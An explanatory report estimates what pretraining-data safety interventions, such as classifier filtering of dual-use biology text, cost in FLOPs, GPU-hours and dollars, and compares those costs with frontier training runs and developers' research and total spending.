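# What pretraining data safety interventions cost in compute and staff

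## Pretraining data interventions and the price of a frontier training run

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developer trains it on a very large collection of writing, called the corpus, by adjusting the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions of the next fragment of text. Most of the finished model's knowledge comes from the corpus. A pretraining data intervention is a change to the corpus made for safety, such as removing documents on how to make a virus more infectious or adding documents that describe an AI system behaving well. These changes cost money because computers have to read or write a great deal of text, experts have to decide what counts as dangerous, and engineers have to check that the resulting model still works. Whether that cost is large depends on what it is compared with. The obvious comparison is the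 price of the training run, which the largest developers seldom disclose.

### How a model comes about, and where the data can change

Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually the largest. The model learns to predict text from a corpus of up to tens of trillions of tokens, which are the units of text it reads and are on average a little shorter than an English word. Midtraining, which some papers call annealing, is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining in which the developer switches to higher-quality data. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant through fine-tuning on example answers and through reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and receives a score. Developers sometimes add continued pretraining, which means training a finished base model on more text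 before post-training. It matters here because a group that never controlled the original run can still do it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters for *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained the models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of more instructive and specialised midtraining data. They skipped formal post-training because their tests needed only answers to single questions.

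Developers have four main ways of changing pretraining text. In document filtering, they remove whole documents on a dangerous topic. In token masking or removal, they either cut only the dangerous passage or use loss masking, which lets the model read certain tokens without learning to predict them. In tagging or rewriting, they either keep the harmful text and label it as harmful, or have a language model reword it into something safer. They can also add synthetic documents, written by a language model, that show the behaviour they want.

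Post-training is cheaper and easier to repeat, but safeguards built in during pretraining last longer. O'Brien and colleagues report that safeguards added in post-training tend to fail after a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, whereas their filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text on biological threats. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was provided to them, for instance through a search tool.

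### What goes on the bill

Scanning is the cost of finding the text to change. The developer has to test every document in the data pool, meaning all the text it searches, which can be several times larger than the text it finally uses. Generation is the cost of having a language model write or rewrite documents. Labels are judgements by experts or other models, used to train a classifier and measure how often it errs. In trial runs, the developer trains smaller models with and without the intervention to see whether it works and what it breaks. Lost data covers the harm from removing useful text along with the dangerous text, and the cost of replacing it. Staff covers the people who design, run and check all of this.

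Only some of these grow with the corpus. Scanning grows almost in proportion to it. Generation grows with the number of synthetic tokens, and therefore with the corpus if the developer wants those tokens to make up a fixed share of it. Lost data scales with the fraction removed, and replacing it gets harder as the corpus approaches the limit of good text available. In their small runs, O'Brien and colleagues easily made up for the lost data by training the filtered models on slightly more than one full pass of the remaining data, until they had seen the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered model.

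The number of labels needed depends on the topic. A classifier that can recognise dual-use virology needs roughly the same number of expert examples whether it then reads a billion documents or a hundred billion. The amount of design work also depends little on the size of the dataset. The cost of trial runs depends partly on the size of the final run, because a developer can test on small models, but a cautious one will want at least one test near full scale. Even "one-off" costs can recur: a new topic needs new labels, a new source of data can make an old classifier less accurate, and somebody has to maintain the pipeline from one model to the next. The distinction between one-off costs and those that grow with the run still matters a great deal in practice, because a fixed cost that is trivial for a laboratory with a billion-dollar run may be unaffordable for one with a thirty-million-dollar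 run.

### Counting the computation

The unit for computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single multiplication or addition. Two approximations do nearly all the work in this field:

- Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens.
- Inference, meaning running a finished model without changing it, takes about 2 × N × D.

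The 2 comes from the forward pass, in which the network processes text and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Training also requires a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much compute, bringing the total to about six operations per parameter per token. The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which becomes noticeable when documents are very long. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for any given token, N should count only the active parameters.

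From these two rules one can work out what scanning should cost relative to training before anyone runs it. Let a classifier with n parameters read a pool of P tokens, for a model with N parameters that will train on D tokens. The scan takes 2nP and the training 6ND, so the ratio is

(1/3) × (n/N) × (P/D).

Scanning exactly the text that the model trains on with a 400-million-parameter classifier adds 1.9% to the training computation for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and 0.03% for one with 400 billion active parameters. The classifier does not have to grow with the model, which is the main reason to expect scanning to take a smaller share of compute at the frontier. This expectation fails if the developer scans a pool ten times the size of the training set, which multiplies the added computation by ten, or replaces the small classifier with a large language model because the small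 one makes too many mistakes.

The same arithmetic is less favorable for generating data. A generator as large as the model being trained uses about a third as much compute to write a token as training on one takes. Generating 1% of the corpus this way adds about 0.3% to the training compute, if every draft is usable.

### From FLOPs to dollars

Developers pay for computing by the GPU-hour, which is one hour on one graphics processor. Denain and Wu (2026) explain how to convert FLOPs to dollars in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, published in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation and money behind AI systems. They divide the FLOPs by the processor's peak speed per second, by utilisation (the share of that speed a job achieves) and by 3,600 to get GPU-hours, then multiply by the rental price to get dollars. For pretraining,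 they assume a utilisation between 0.15 and 0.35 and a price between $1.50 and $3.00 per GPU-hour.

Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens takes 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs. An Nvidia H100, for several years the standard processor for this work, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 25% utilisation it performs 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs in an hour, so the run takes about 25,600 GPU-hours and costs $51,000 at $2 an hour. The values in Denain and Wu's ranges give costs from $27,000 to $128,000. Defensible estimates therefore differ by a factor of almost five, even though the model's size and data are fully public.

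Differences in utilisation also mean that a safety measure can take a much larger share of a training run's GPU-hours than of its FLOPs. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used an estimated 0.83% of the training FLOPs, but the paper also reports that the whole filtering job took about a day and a half on 80 H100s. That is 2,880 GPU-hours, or between 7% and 16% of what the training run would need at the utilisations above. Part of the gap probably arose because the first stage, a keyword filter, runs on CPUs and leaves the GPUs idle.

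Such gaps are also likely more generally, because scanning and generation are both inference, which often keeps a processor less busy than training does. The problem is worse for generation, because a model writes one token at a time and the processor spends much of its time waiting on memory, whereas a classifier can process a whole document at once. Denain and Wu assume low utilisation for reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of generation, but their figures are inconsistent. The main text of their article gives a range of 0.05 to 0.20, and the appendix gives 0.01 to 0.10. On either range, the dollar share of generated documents is likely to be several times their FLOP share unless the job is very well engineered.

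The rental price is less certain than it looks. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), one-year H100 rentals fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, probably paid an effective rate of about $1.95 in 2024. Prices may not have kept falling. Anthropic told prospective investors in 2026 that customers wanted more computing capacity than it had, and that capacity bought at short notice "typically carries a higher cost per unit", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

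Rental prices can also overstate what a developer spends on a run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) compared two ways of estimating the cost. One multiplies the chip-hours by a cloud rental price. The other spreads the purchase price of the hardware over its working life, adds 23% for networking, and adds the cost of energy. The cloud method gave figures about twice as high on average. According to the paper, it probably overestimates the cost because most frontier developers own their hardware or have private rental agreements. A figure based on rental prices is a better estimate of what an outsider would have to pay.

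### What a frontier run costs

The best-documented large run is that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Epoch AI based its estimate on the computer cluster rather than a FLOP count, because the evidence on the cluster was better. Relying partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, it estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. The middle of those three ranges gives roughly 185 million GPU-hours and $390 million. The run would have cost $130 million if every input were at the low end and $1.2 billion if every input were at the high end. Neither extreme is likely, but outsiders cannot estimate the cost precisely.

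Many well-known commercial models cost far less. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, took 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train, which would cost $22 million to $112 million at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in a blog post by Willison (2025). A $1 million safety measure would add a few per cent to the cost of such a run and a quarter of one per cent to the cost of GPT-4.5's.

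Less evidence is available on the largest training runs. The first model in Epoch AI's dataset to pass 10²⁶ FLOPs was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest published estimate is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch still listed as the largest known training run in July 2026. A run of that size would cost between $600 million and $2.8 billion under Denain and Wu's conversion. The lower part of that range is more likely, because they deliberately assumed low utilisations to suit the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections, and because a developer that trains partly in 8-bit arithmetic gets more operations out of each hour of chip time.

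No closed model released in 2026 appears to have a published FLOP estimate. The closest thing is a remark about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. In an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026), OpenAI president Greg Brockman called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, but he didn't say how long the run took.

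A rough estimate is still possible. The GPUs were of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and Epoch AI counts one of the common Blackwell chips as about 2.5 H100s. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs in 30 days and cost about $360 million at $2 per H100-equivalent hour. They would match Grok 4's training compute in a little over two months. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and a model exactly on that trend a year after Grok 4 would need 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOPs. On these assumptions, Astra would have had to train for eleven months to reach that figure. That is a long time for one run, so Astra may well be below the trend, but a larger cluster or 8-bit arithmetic would shorten the time, and OpenAI has not confirmed either way.

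These estimates differ in quality too. When developers disclose too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI has inferred it from the model's benchmark scores. This method is reasonable for counting large models but a poor basis for judging whether a filter costs 0.4% or 0.8% of a particular run.

### The final run is the smaller part of the research bill

Every figure so far refers to the final training run, the one that produces the released model. Before that run, a developer runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data, tries ideas that fail and trains models that it never releases. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% of that went to the final runs of released models.

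The $5 billion is itself partly an estimate. Epoch AI took it from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, when the figures for the last quarter were still projections. The documents gave $3 billion for training computation and $1 billion for research computation, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch guessed that this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion of research computation for 2024. If the guess is wrong, the total changes by perhaps $1 billion in either direction, and the final training runs still account for roughly a tenth of it.

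Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending, which let Denain and Wu check whether OpenAI was unusual. Final runs took 12.3% of research computing spend at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost they could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share drops to 12.2%, which they treat as a lower bound because they could not also remove Hailuo's experiments from the total. Three companies are a small sample, but they differ in size by a factor of more than twenty, and final runs were a small part of research computing spend at all three.

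This matters for safety measures because some of their costs, including trial runs and most of the work on synthetic documents, fall under experiments rather than the final run. A developer that already uses nine-tenths of its research compute on experiments can fit in a few more trials, although each one displaces a trial of something else. The comparison is in dollars. Experiments account for a smaller share of actual FLOPs than of spending because, as Denain and Wu point out, they keep processors less busy than final runs do.

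Compute is also only part of a model's cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* broke down the full development cost of several models, including experiments. Research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost with employee equity included and 19–33% without it. With equity included, hardware accounted for 47–64% and energy for 2–6%. Expressing a data intervention's cost as a percentage of training FLOPs omits staff, which may be the largest cost for some interventions.

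Staff make up a smaller share of whole-company spending because it also includes serving customers, marketing and much else. Staff accounted for about 15% of spending at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and about 23% at Z.ai in the first half of that year, based on figures Epoch AI compiled. Epoch could find only a combined figure for Anthropic's staff and all other non-compute costs.

### The same bill against three denominators

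The broadest spending figure to compare an intervention's cost against is a company's total spending. Anthropic's became easier to see in 2026, when the company filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Anthropic does not publish how this divides between uses, but Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use of Claude. It reached that figure by subtracting the cost of serving paying customers and an upper limit for the cost of free access. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the same six months, so total operating spending was about $17 billion.

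The filing also shows that earlier estimates based on press reports can be far off. Epoch AI had used a figure of $9.7 billion for Anthropic's total expenses in 2025, based on reports of the company's own optimistic projections. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, the prospectus puts revenue for that year at nearly $4.6 billion and the operating loss above $8 billion, which implies spending of more than $12 billion. Any estimate of safety spending as a share of total expenses that used the older figure was therefore too high by a quarter or more.

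The evidence for OpenAI is less direct. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites costs of $34 billion in 2025, from an audited statement that reached the press but that OpenAI has not filed publicly. Epoch AI's documentation puts OpenAI's cloud spending that year at $16.3 billion, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says OpenAI's computation in 2025 was split about evenly between research and serving users. If cloud spending was split the same way, research accounted for a little over $8 billion.

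The table compares an illustrative safety programme, costing $10 million a year in total, with three companies' annual spending on final training runs, on research computation and overall. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the cost of the final runs is assumed to be one-tenth of research computation, about OpenAI's share in 2024. Anthropic's figures are double those for the first half of 2026, and MiniMax's total is scaled up from nine months of accounts to twelve.

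| Developer and period | Final runs | Research computation | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $32 million; bill is 31% | $141 million; 7% | about $420 million; 2.4% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $0.8 billion; 1.2% | about $8.2 billion; 0.12% | $34 billion; 0.03% |
| Anthropic, 2026 at first-half pace | about $1.2 billion; 0.8% | at least $11.9 billion; 0.08% | about $34 billion; 0.03% |

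Across each row, the share represented by $10 million falls by a factor of thirteen at MiniMax and by about thirty or forty at the two larger companies. If final runs took a quarter of research computation rather than a tenth, the first-column figures for OpenAI and Anthropic would fall to about 0.5% and 0.3%. For MiniMax, Denain and Wu give $141 million for four quarters, while Epoch AI's company breakdown gives $142 million for three of them. The two figures must differ in what they include, but the effect on the table is slight.

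Reading down a column shows the effect of fixed costs. A programme that is mostly labels and salaries would cost MiniMax about as much as it would cost OpenAI, and for MiniMax that would equal almost a third of the cost of the year's final runs. A programme that is mostly scanning would cost MiniMax less because its corpus is smaller. Claims that data interventions are affordable should therefore specify which developers they cover.

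The three denominators suit different purposes. The final run is the right comparison for a technical claim, because the safety measure and the run process the same text and the ratio carries over to other models once their sizes are known. Research compute is closer to the choice a laboratory faces, since a team that wants GPUs for a filter or a trial run competes with other research teams for them. Total spending shows whether a company could afford the measure at all, and the largest developers in 2026 almost certainly could. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, more than in the whole first half. But any safety measure looks negligible next to total spending, which is a reason to distrust the comparison when a company makes it about itself.

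The cost of a final training run and a company's research compute budget can move in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5, while the company's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A filter that cost the same for both models would therefore have been a larger share of the final run's cost for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but a smaller share of the research budget.

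## Scanning the corpus with classifiers

A corpus of trillions of tokens is too large for people to read, so developers rely mostly on classifiers to find dangerous text. A classifier scores each document on how likely it is to belong to an unwanted category, and the developer removes the documents that score above a chosen threshold. A classifier can be as simple as a word list or as large as a commercial language model. The price per token differs enormously between these, so the cost of a scan depends mostly on which classifiers the developer uses and how much text each one processes.

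### The cost ratio

The ratio given earlier assumed that one classifier reads the whole data pool. Developers can avoid this with a filter cascade, in which a cheap test reads everything and passes only suspect documents to a costlier classifier. Let e be the share of the pool's tokens that reaches the costlier classifier. For a classifier with n parameters, a pool of P tokens and a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens, the earlier ratio then gains one factor:

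(n / 3N) × e × (P / D)

This share of the training computation falls as the trained model grows. The size of the classifier depends on how hard the topic is to recognise, and e depends on how common the topic is and how well the quick test separates it from other text. Neither changes with the size of the trained model. A larger model usually trains on more text, but the pool grows too, so P/D stays roughly the same.

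The table applies the formula to classifiers of several sizes, for a pool exactly as large as the training set.

| Classifier and share of text it reads | Trained model of 6.9 billion parameters | Trained model of 100 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 122 million parameters, all text | 0.6% | 0.04% |
| 395 million parameters, 18% of text | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| 395 million parameters, all text | 1.9% | 0.13% |
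| 9 billion parameters, all text | 43% | 3% |
| 70 billion parameters, all text | 338% | 23% |

These figures are slightly too low for small classifiers, because the rule of 2n FLOPs per token omits some of the computation. Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimate in *CoLoR-Filter* that a 150-million-parameter model uses about 5 × 10⁸ FLOPs per token, whereas the rule gives 3 × 10⁸.

Their method, CoLoR-Filter, also shows how quickly the size of the candidate pool can dominate the compute used for scanning. It selects text for quality by scoring each candidate document with two small models, one of them fine-tuned on the kind of text the developer wants, and keeping the documents that the fine-tuned model predicts better. With two 150-million-parameter models choosing data for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, the formula gives scanning compute of about 8% of training compute if the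 developer keeps every candidate. If the developer considers twelve candidates for each one it keeps, selection takes as much compute as training. Brandfonbrener and colleagues could justify using that much compute because their selected data matched randomly chosen data with up to 25 times fewer training tokens. A safety filter normally doesn't offset the compute it uses by making training more efficient.

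### A two-stage filter, step by step

In the most fully documented safety scan, O'Brien and colleagues filtered their 550 billion tokens to remove text on dual-use biology. They used a keyword list followed by a small neural classifier.

The researchers built the list from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had already marked as relevant to biological threats. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, to extract technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, then used it again to check that each term was relevant on its own. They compared how often each term appeared in these papers and in general biology papers, and kept it only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the threat-related papers. This left 6,178 terms.

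The filter then searches every document for these terms. A document with fewer than two of them goes straight into the training set. This step cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents and 90.64% of the midtraining documents. String matching needs no GPU, and a developer can spread it across all available CPUs.

On a labelled test set, a list of this kind found 98% of the threat-related documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were threat-related. The test was hard because many of its harmless documents were biology papers or web pages that the list had already flagged, so 44% is a poor guide to precision on the open web. The false alarms still show why someone might want a second check before discarding flagged text.

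The second check uses ModernBERT-Large, an encoder with 395 million parameters. An encoder reads a passage as a whole and represents it as numbers instead of writing text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 198,184 labelled documents, some from experts and some labelled or rewritten by language models. It can read up to 8,192 tokens at once, so the filter splits longer documents into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. Two older encoders did worse in early tests, which the researchers attributed to their shorter context windows.

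A developer can also skip the second-stage classifier and delete everything the list flags. O'Brien and colleagues trained models both ways. Skipping the classifier saves GPU time but removes more text. In the midtraining data, the list alone removed 9.36% of documents and the full cascade removed 4.96%, so the classifier kept almost half of what the list had flagged, or about 3.9 million documents. This took only 0.02% of the training computation, though the value of that text depends on its effect on the finished model.

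The cascade saves less compute than the document counts suggest. The list sent 8.4% of pretraining documents to ModernBERT, but the reported FLOPs imply that ModernBERT processed about 17% of the tokens. If the FLOP estimate excludes padding, the flagged documents were about twice as long as average. This is plausible because long documents, such as scientific papers, have more chances to contain two listed terms. When using the formula to plan a cascade, it is better to estimate e from tokens, because the share of documents may be only about half the share of tokens.

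### The filter's cost in FLOPs

O'Brien and colleagues counted the FLOPs for their most compute-intensive setup, in which the full cascade covers both pretraining and midtraining text. They compared that count with the 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs for training one model. Each separate job's share is its FLOPs divided by the training figure.

| Job | FLOPs | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B distillation | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 0.14% |
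| Llama 3.3 70B synthetic data generation | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 0.42% |
| Training ModernBERT | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Filtering the pretraining text | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 0.22% |
| Filtering the midtraining text | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Total | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | 0.83% |

About 70% of the total is set-up, which a developer does once per topic. In distillation, the large Llama model judges documents and ModernBERT is trained on its judgements. The synthetic data consists of rewritten versions of the labelled papers. Only the two filtering rows grow with the corpus, and together they come to about 0.25% of training.

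The appendix shows that ModernBERT's reading accounts for less than a third of the 0.83%, although the paper's main text attributes the whole figure to ModernBERT filtering and explains its low value by the classifier's small size and the few documents it had to read. Scanning compute grows with the corpus and is needed again for every new dataset, but most of the 0.83% is set-up. A developer with ten times as much text would therefore need ten times the compute for scanning and no extra compute for set-up.

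The 0.83% also depends on an unusual denominator. The standard rule puts training at 6 × N × D FLOPs, but O'Brien and colleagues measured about 8.32 × N × D. They attribute the excess mainly to activation checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed. The filter comes to 1.2% of the standard count of about 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs, and the scan alone to 0.34%. The larger count reflects what the GPUs did, but comparisons between papers should use the standard count because most other papers use it.

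The largest row in the table of FLOPs, for synthetic data, is uncertain because the table lists the 70-billion-parameter Llama, while the paper's text describes rewriting with an 8-billion-parameter version. This may be only a labelling error, but if the researchers calculated the FLOPs for the larger model and actually used the smaller one, the true total would be nearer 0.46% of training.

### The same filter in GPU-hours

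Filtering looks much larger relative to training when measured in GPU-hours than in FLOPs. The filtering job took 2,880 GPU-hours, about 18% of the 15,632 needed to train one model, while its two filtering rows account for 0.25% of the FLOPs. The 18% is above the earlier estimate of 7% to 16% because the actual training run achieved 56% utilisation, well above the range assumed there, and so needed fewer GPU-hours.

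Dividing the FLOPs in those rows by what the job's 80 H100s could have done in its 36 hours gives a utilisation of about 0.75%. At 25% utilisation the same reading would have taken about 87 GPU-hours. The relation between the two ways of counting is

share of GPU-hours = share of FLOPs × (utilisation in training ÷ utilisation in scanning)

and here the ratio in brackets is about 75.

O'Brien and colleagues do not explain the gap, so its causes have to be inferred. One is probably the CPU-bound keyword stage, which tested nearly 500 million documents against more than 6,000 terms. Another may be numerical precision. The researchers trained ModernBERT in 32-bit arithmetic. If they also ran it in 32-bit, the chip's ordinary peak would be about a fifteenth of the 16-bit peak used above, and utilisation would be about 11%. Small batches, padding and slow reading from disk could account for some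 of the rest. The 36 hours may also have included work beyond the filtering rows, but counting every FLOP in the table raises utilisation to only 2.6% of the 16-bit peak.

At $2 an hour the job cost about $5,800, so there was little reason to make it more efficient. An engineer who spent two weeks halving the cost would have saved less than $3,000. The figure is good evidence of what a competent research team pays for a first attempt, but weak evidence of the minimum cost of scanning. A laboratory scanning a hundred times as much text has a much stronger reason to tune the job.

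Scanning takes a smaller share of GPU-hours as the trained model grows, just as it does with FLOPs. If a developer ran this scan just as inefficiently for a model with 100 billion active parameters, and trained that model as efficiently as this one, the scan would take a little over 1% of the training GPU-hours. A poorly engineered scan can add noticeably to the GPU-hours needed for a small model, but it would have to be much less efficient than this one to do so for a large model.

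### How large the classifier has to be

All of this assumes that a model of a few hundred million parameters can recognise dangerous text well enough. The best public evidence from a frontier developer is Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The paper tests six methods, which need very different amounts of compute, for identifying text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

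The method that used the least compute searched each document for a list of named entities and scored it by how densely they appeared. Next came fastText, a very simple classifier that adds up learned weights for words and pairs of words. A small language model, much smaller than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and fine-tuned on labelled examples, used orders of magnitude more compute than fastText. The methods that used the most compute relied on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large commercial model. In one, researchers gave it written rules and asked it to flag documents that broke them. In another, which works like CoLoR-Filter, they compared how easily two versions of the model could predict a document, one of them trained heavily on harmful text.

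Chen and colleagues scored most of these classifiers by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags). Sonnet with written rules scored highest, at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so they scanned it with the small model.

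No cost in FLOPs or GPU-hours was reported, and Anthropic has not disclosed Sonnet's size. By the formula, though, a classifier as large as the model being trained adds a third to the training computation if it reads the whole corpus once. Reading the written rules along with each document adds more. Two points of F1 would be a small gain for that much extra computation.

Having the small model read everything and Sonnet read only what it flagged would reduce the expense, but Chen and colleagues found that a two-step filter combining the two did worse than the small model alone. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge than one trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differed too much from the test documents, which language models had written, and that written rules may capture a subtle idea of harm less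 well than labelled examples do. Adding the list of named entities to the small model didn't consistently improve results either, so they used the small model alone.

The classifier that ranked first on synthetic test documents failed on the corpus it was meant for, which is a reason to be careful with F1 scores. The result also weakens the assumption that a developer with a bigger budget could get a better filter by using a bigger classifier. Sonnet was too expensive for a full scan, but the two-step filter failed because of its accuracy.

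*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives further reason to doubt that size is what matters. Rathi and Radford classified individual tokens, so that a filter could mask a dangerous passage and leave the rest of the document. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping general biology.

A word such as "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security, depending on the words on both sides of it. An ordinary language model uses only the words before it. Rathi and Radford therefore trained pairs of small models, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left, and joined their internal representations of each token. They then fitted a linear probe, which computes a score as a weighted sum of the values in the joined representation and leaves the models unchanged. The table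 gives the F1 scores on web documents held back for testing.

| Model under the probe | F1 on test documents |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large, 395 million parameters | 0.812 |
| One-piece encoder trained on educational web text, 65 million | 0.834 |
| Pair of models, 61 million each | 0.880 |
| The same pair, with half the training text from medical research | 0.877 |
| Pair of 113-million-parameter models | 0.885 |
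| Pair of 224-million-parameter models (final version) | 0.894 |

The pair of 61-million-parameter models clearly beats ModernBERT with less than a third as many parameters in total. Medical training text raised the score on a validation set of mostly academic papers but slightly lowered it on web documents. Each further increase in size brought a small gain. But the final version does not obviously use less compute than ModernBERT. Rathi and Radford call it a 224-million-parameter model, but for the earlier versions they count only the parameters of one direction's model, so the final pair probably has about 448 million.

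The comparison also puts ModernBERT at a disadvantage, because only a probe was fitted to it, whereas O'Brien's group retrained the whole model for its task. The table is evidence that a small model trained on suitable text can provide better representations for a probe than a larger general one, but not that a fully fine-tuned ModernBERT would do worse.

Rathi and Radford say that running their classifiers takes a small fraction of pretraining compute, but they do not report a measurement. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the formula gives about 8% of pretraining compute if the final pair has 448 million parameters. Training the pair would have taken roughly another 10%, assuming the same ratio of text to parameters as for the smallest pair. For a model fifty times larger, both shares would fall below 1%.

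They also had a much larger classifier, which they used to label the probe's training data. It combined Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many with a recognisable meaning. Tokens counted as medical if they strongly activated at least two medical features. They considered running this classifier over the whole corpus but decided it would take too much computation. For a 1.8-billion-parameter model they were right, because a full pass through 9 billion parameters takes 1.7 times as much computation as training the smaller model on the same text. Even stopping at the layer where the autoencoder sits would have taken more computation than the training.

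At 100 billion active parameters the same pass would add 3%, which a developer might accept for a very important filter. But Rathi and Radford had a second objection that applies at any model size, which was that earlier research had found sparse autoencoders to be less accurate classifiers than simple probes. They therefore used the autoencoder to label a sample and trained the small classifier on that labeled sample.

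Token-level filtering also affects cost through e. In the educational web text that they scanned, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. Even an error-free first stage could therefore have cleared at most 23% of documents, whereas O'Brien's keyword list cleared 91%. Medicine is a much broader topic than dual-use biology, and with a narrower target, more documents would contain no target tokens. Still, a developer that wants to catch stray sentences should expect its classifier to process a larger share of the corpus than it would if the developer removed whole documents.

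### GPU-hours for large labelling passes

Safety researchers have published very few measured scanning times. Much more data exists on quality scans, in which developers score web documents to find those worth training on. In both kinds of scan, a large language model labels a sample of documents, developers train a small classifier on the labels, and the classifier then scores the whole corpus.

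*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French language models, states that scoring 6.5 billion English web documents with a fine-tuned encoder took roughly 2,800 GPU-hours, and scoring 1 billion French ones took about 800. *CCI3.0-HQ* (2024), which describes a Chinese training corpus, states that scoring about 1.5 billion samples with a classifier of about 0.5 billion parameters took 9,700 GPU-hours on A100s, the generation of Nvidia chips before the H100.

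| Scan | Documents | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per million documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gaperon*, English | 6.5 billion | 2,800 | 0.4 |
| *Gaperon*, French | 1 billion | 800 | 0.8 |
| *CCI3.0-HQ* | 1.5 billion | 9,700 | 6.5 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, all documents | 0.5 billion | 2,880 | 5.8 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, documents that reached ModernBERT | 43 million | 2,880 | 67 |

GPU time per document varies fifteenfold between the quality scans alone. Part of this must come from differences in hardware, classifier size and document length, but the reports don't describe these fully enough to separate their effects. At the English rate from *Gaperon*, a classifier could have read every document in O'Brien's corpus in about 215 GPU-hours, or 1.4% of the training run, without any keyword list. At the rate from *CCI3.0-HQ*, it would have needed about 3,200 GPU-hours, or 21%. The safety filter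 therefore used a lot of GPU time for the amount of text its classifier read, but a single-stage scan could have used just as much.

At $2 an hour, the English scan would cost $5,600 and the Chinese one at most $19,400, since A100s rent for less than H100s. A university group could afford either. Even at the worst rate in the table, a laboratory with a corpus a hundred times larger would pay only a few million dollars.

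Some developers avoid GPUs altogether for the main pass. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), on a Turkish language model, reports two attempts to do this with fastText. The first classifier, trained on about 6,000 documents scored by a language model, reached only about 54% accuracy. A Turkish encoder trained on the same labels did much better, with 71% exact agreement, but it processed about 96 documents a second, too slow for the corpus. The developers then used the encoder to make about 480,000 keep-or-discard decisions and trained a new fastText classifier on those. This classifier agreed with the encoder on 94.4% of a batch the encoder had not seen, and it processed about 8,880 documents a second.

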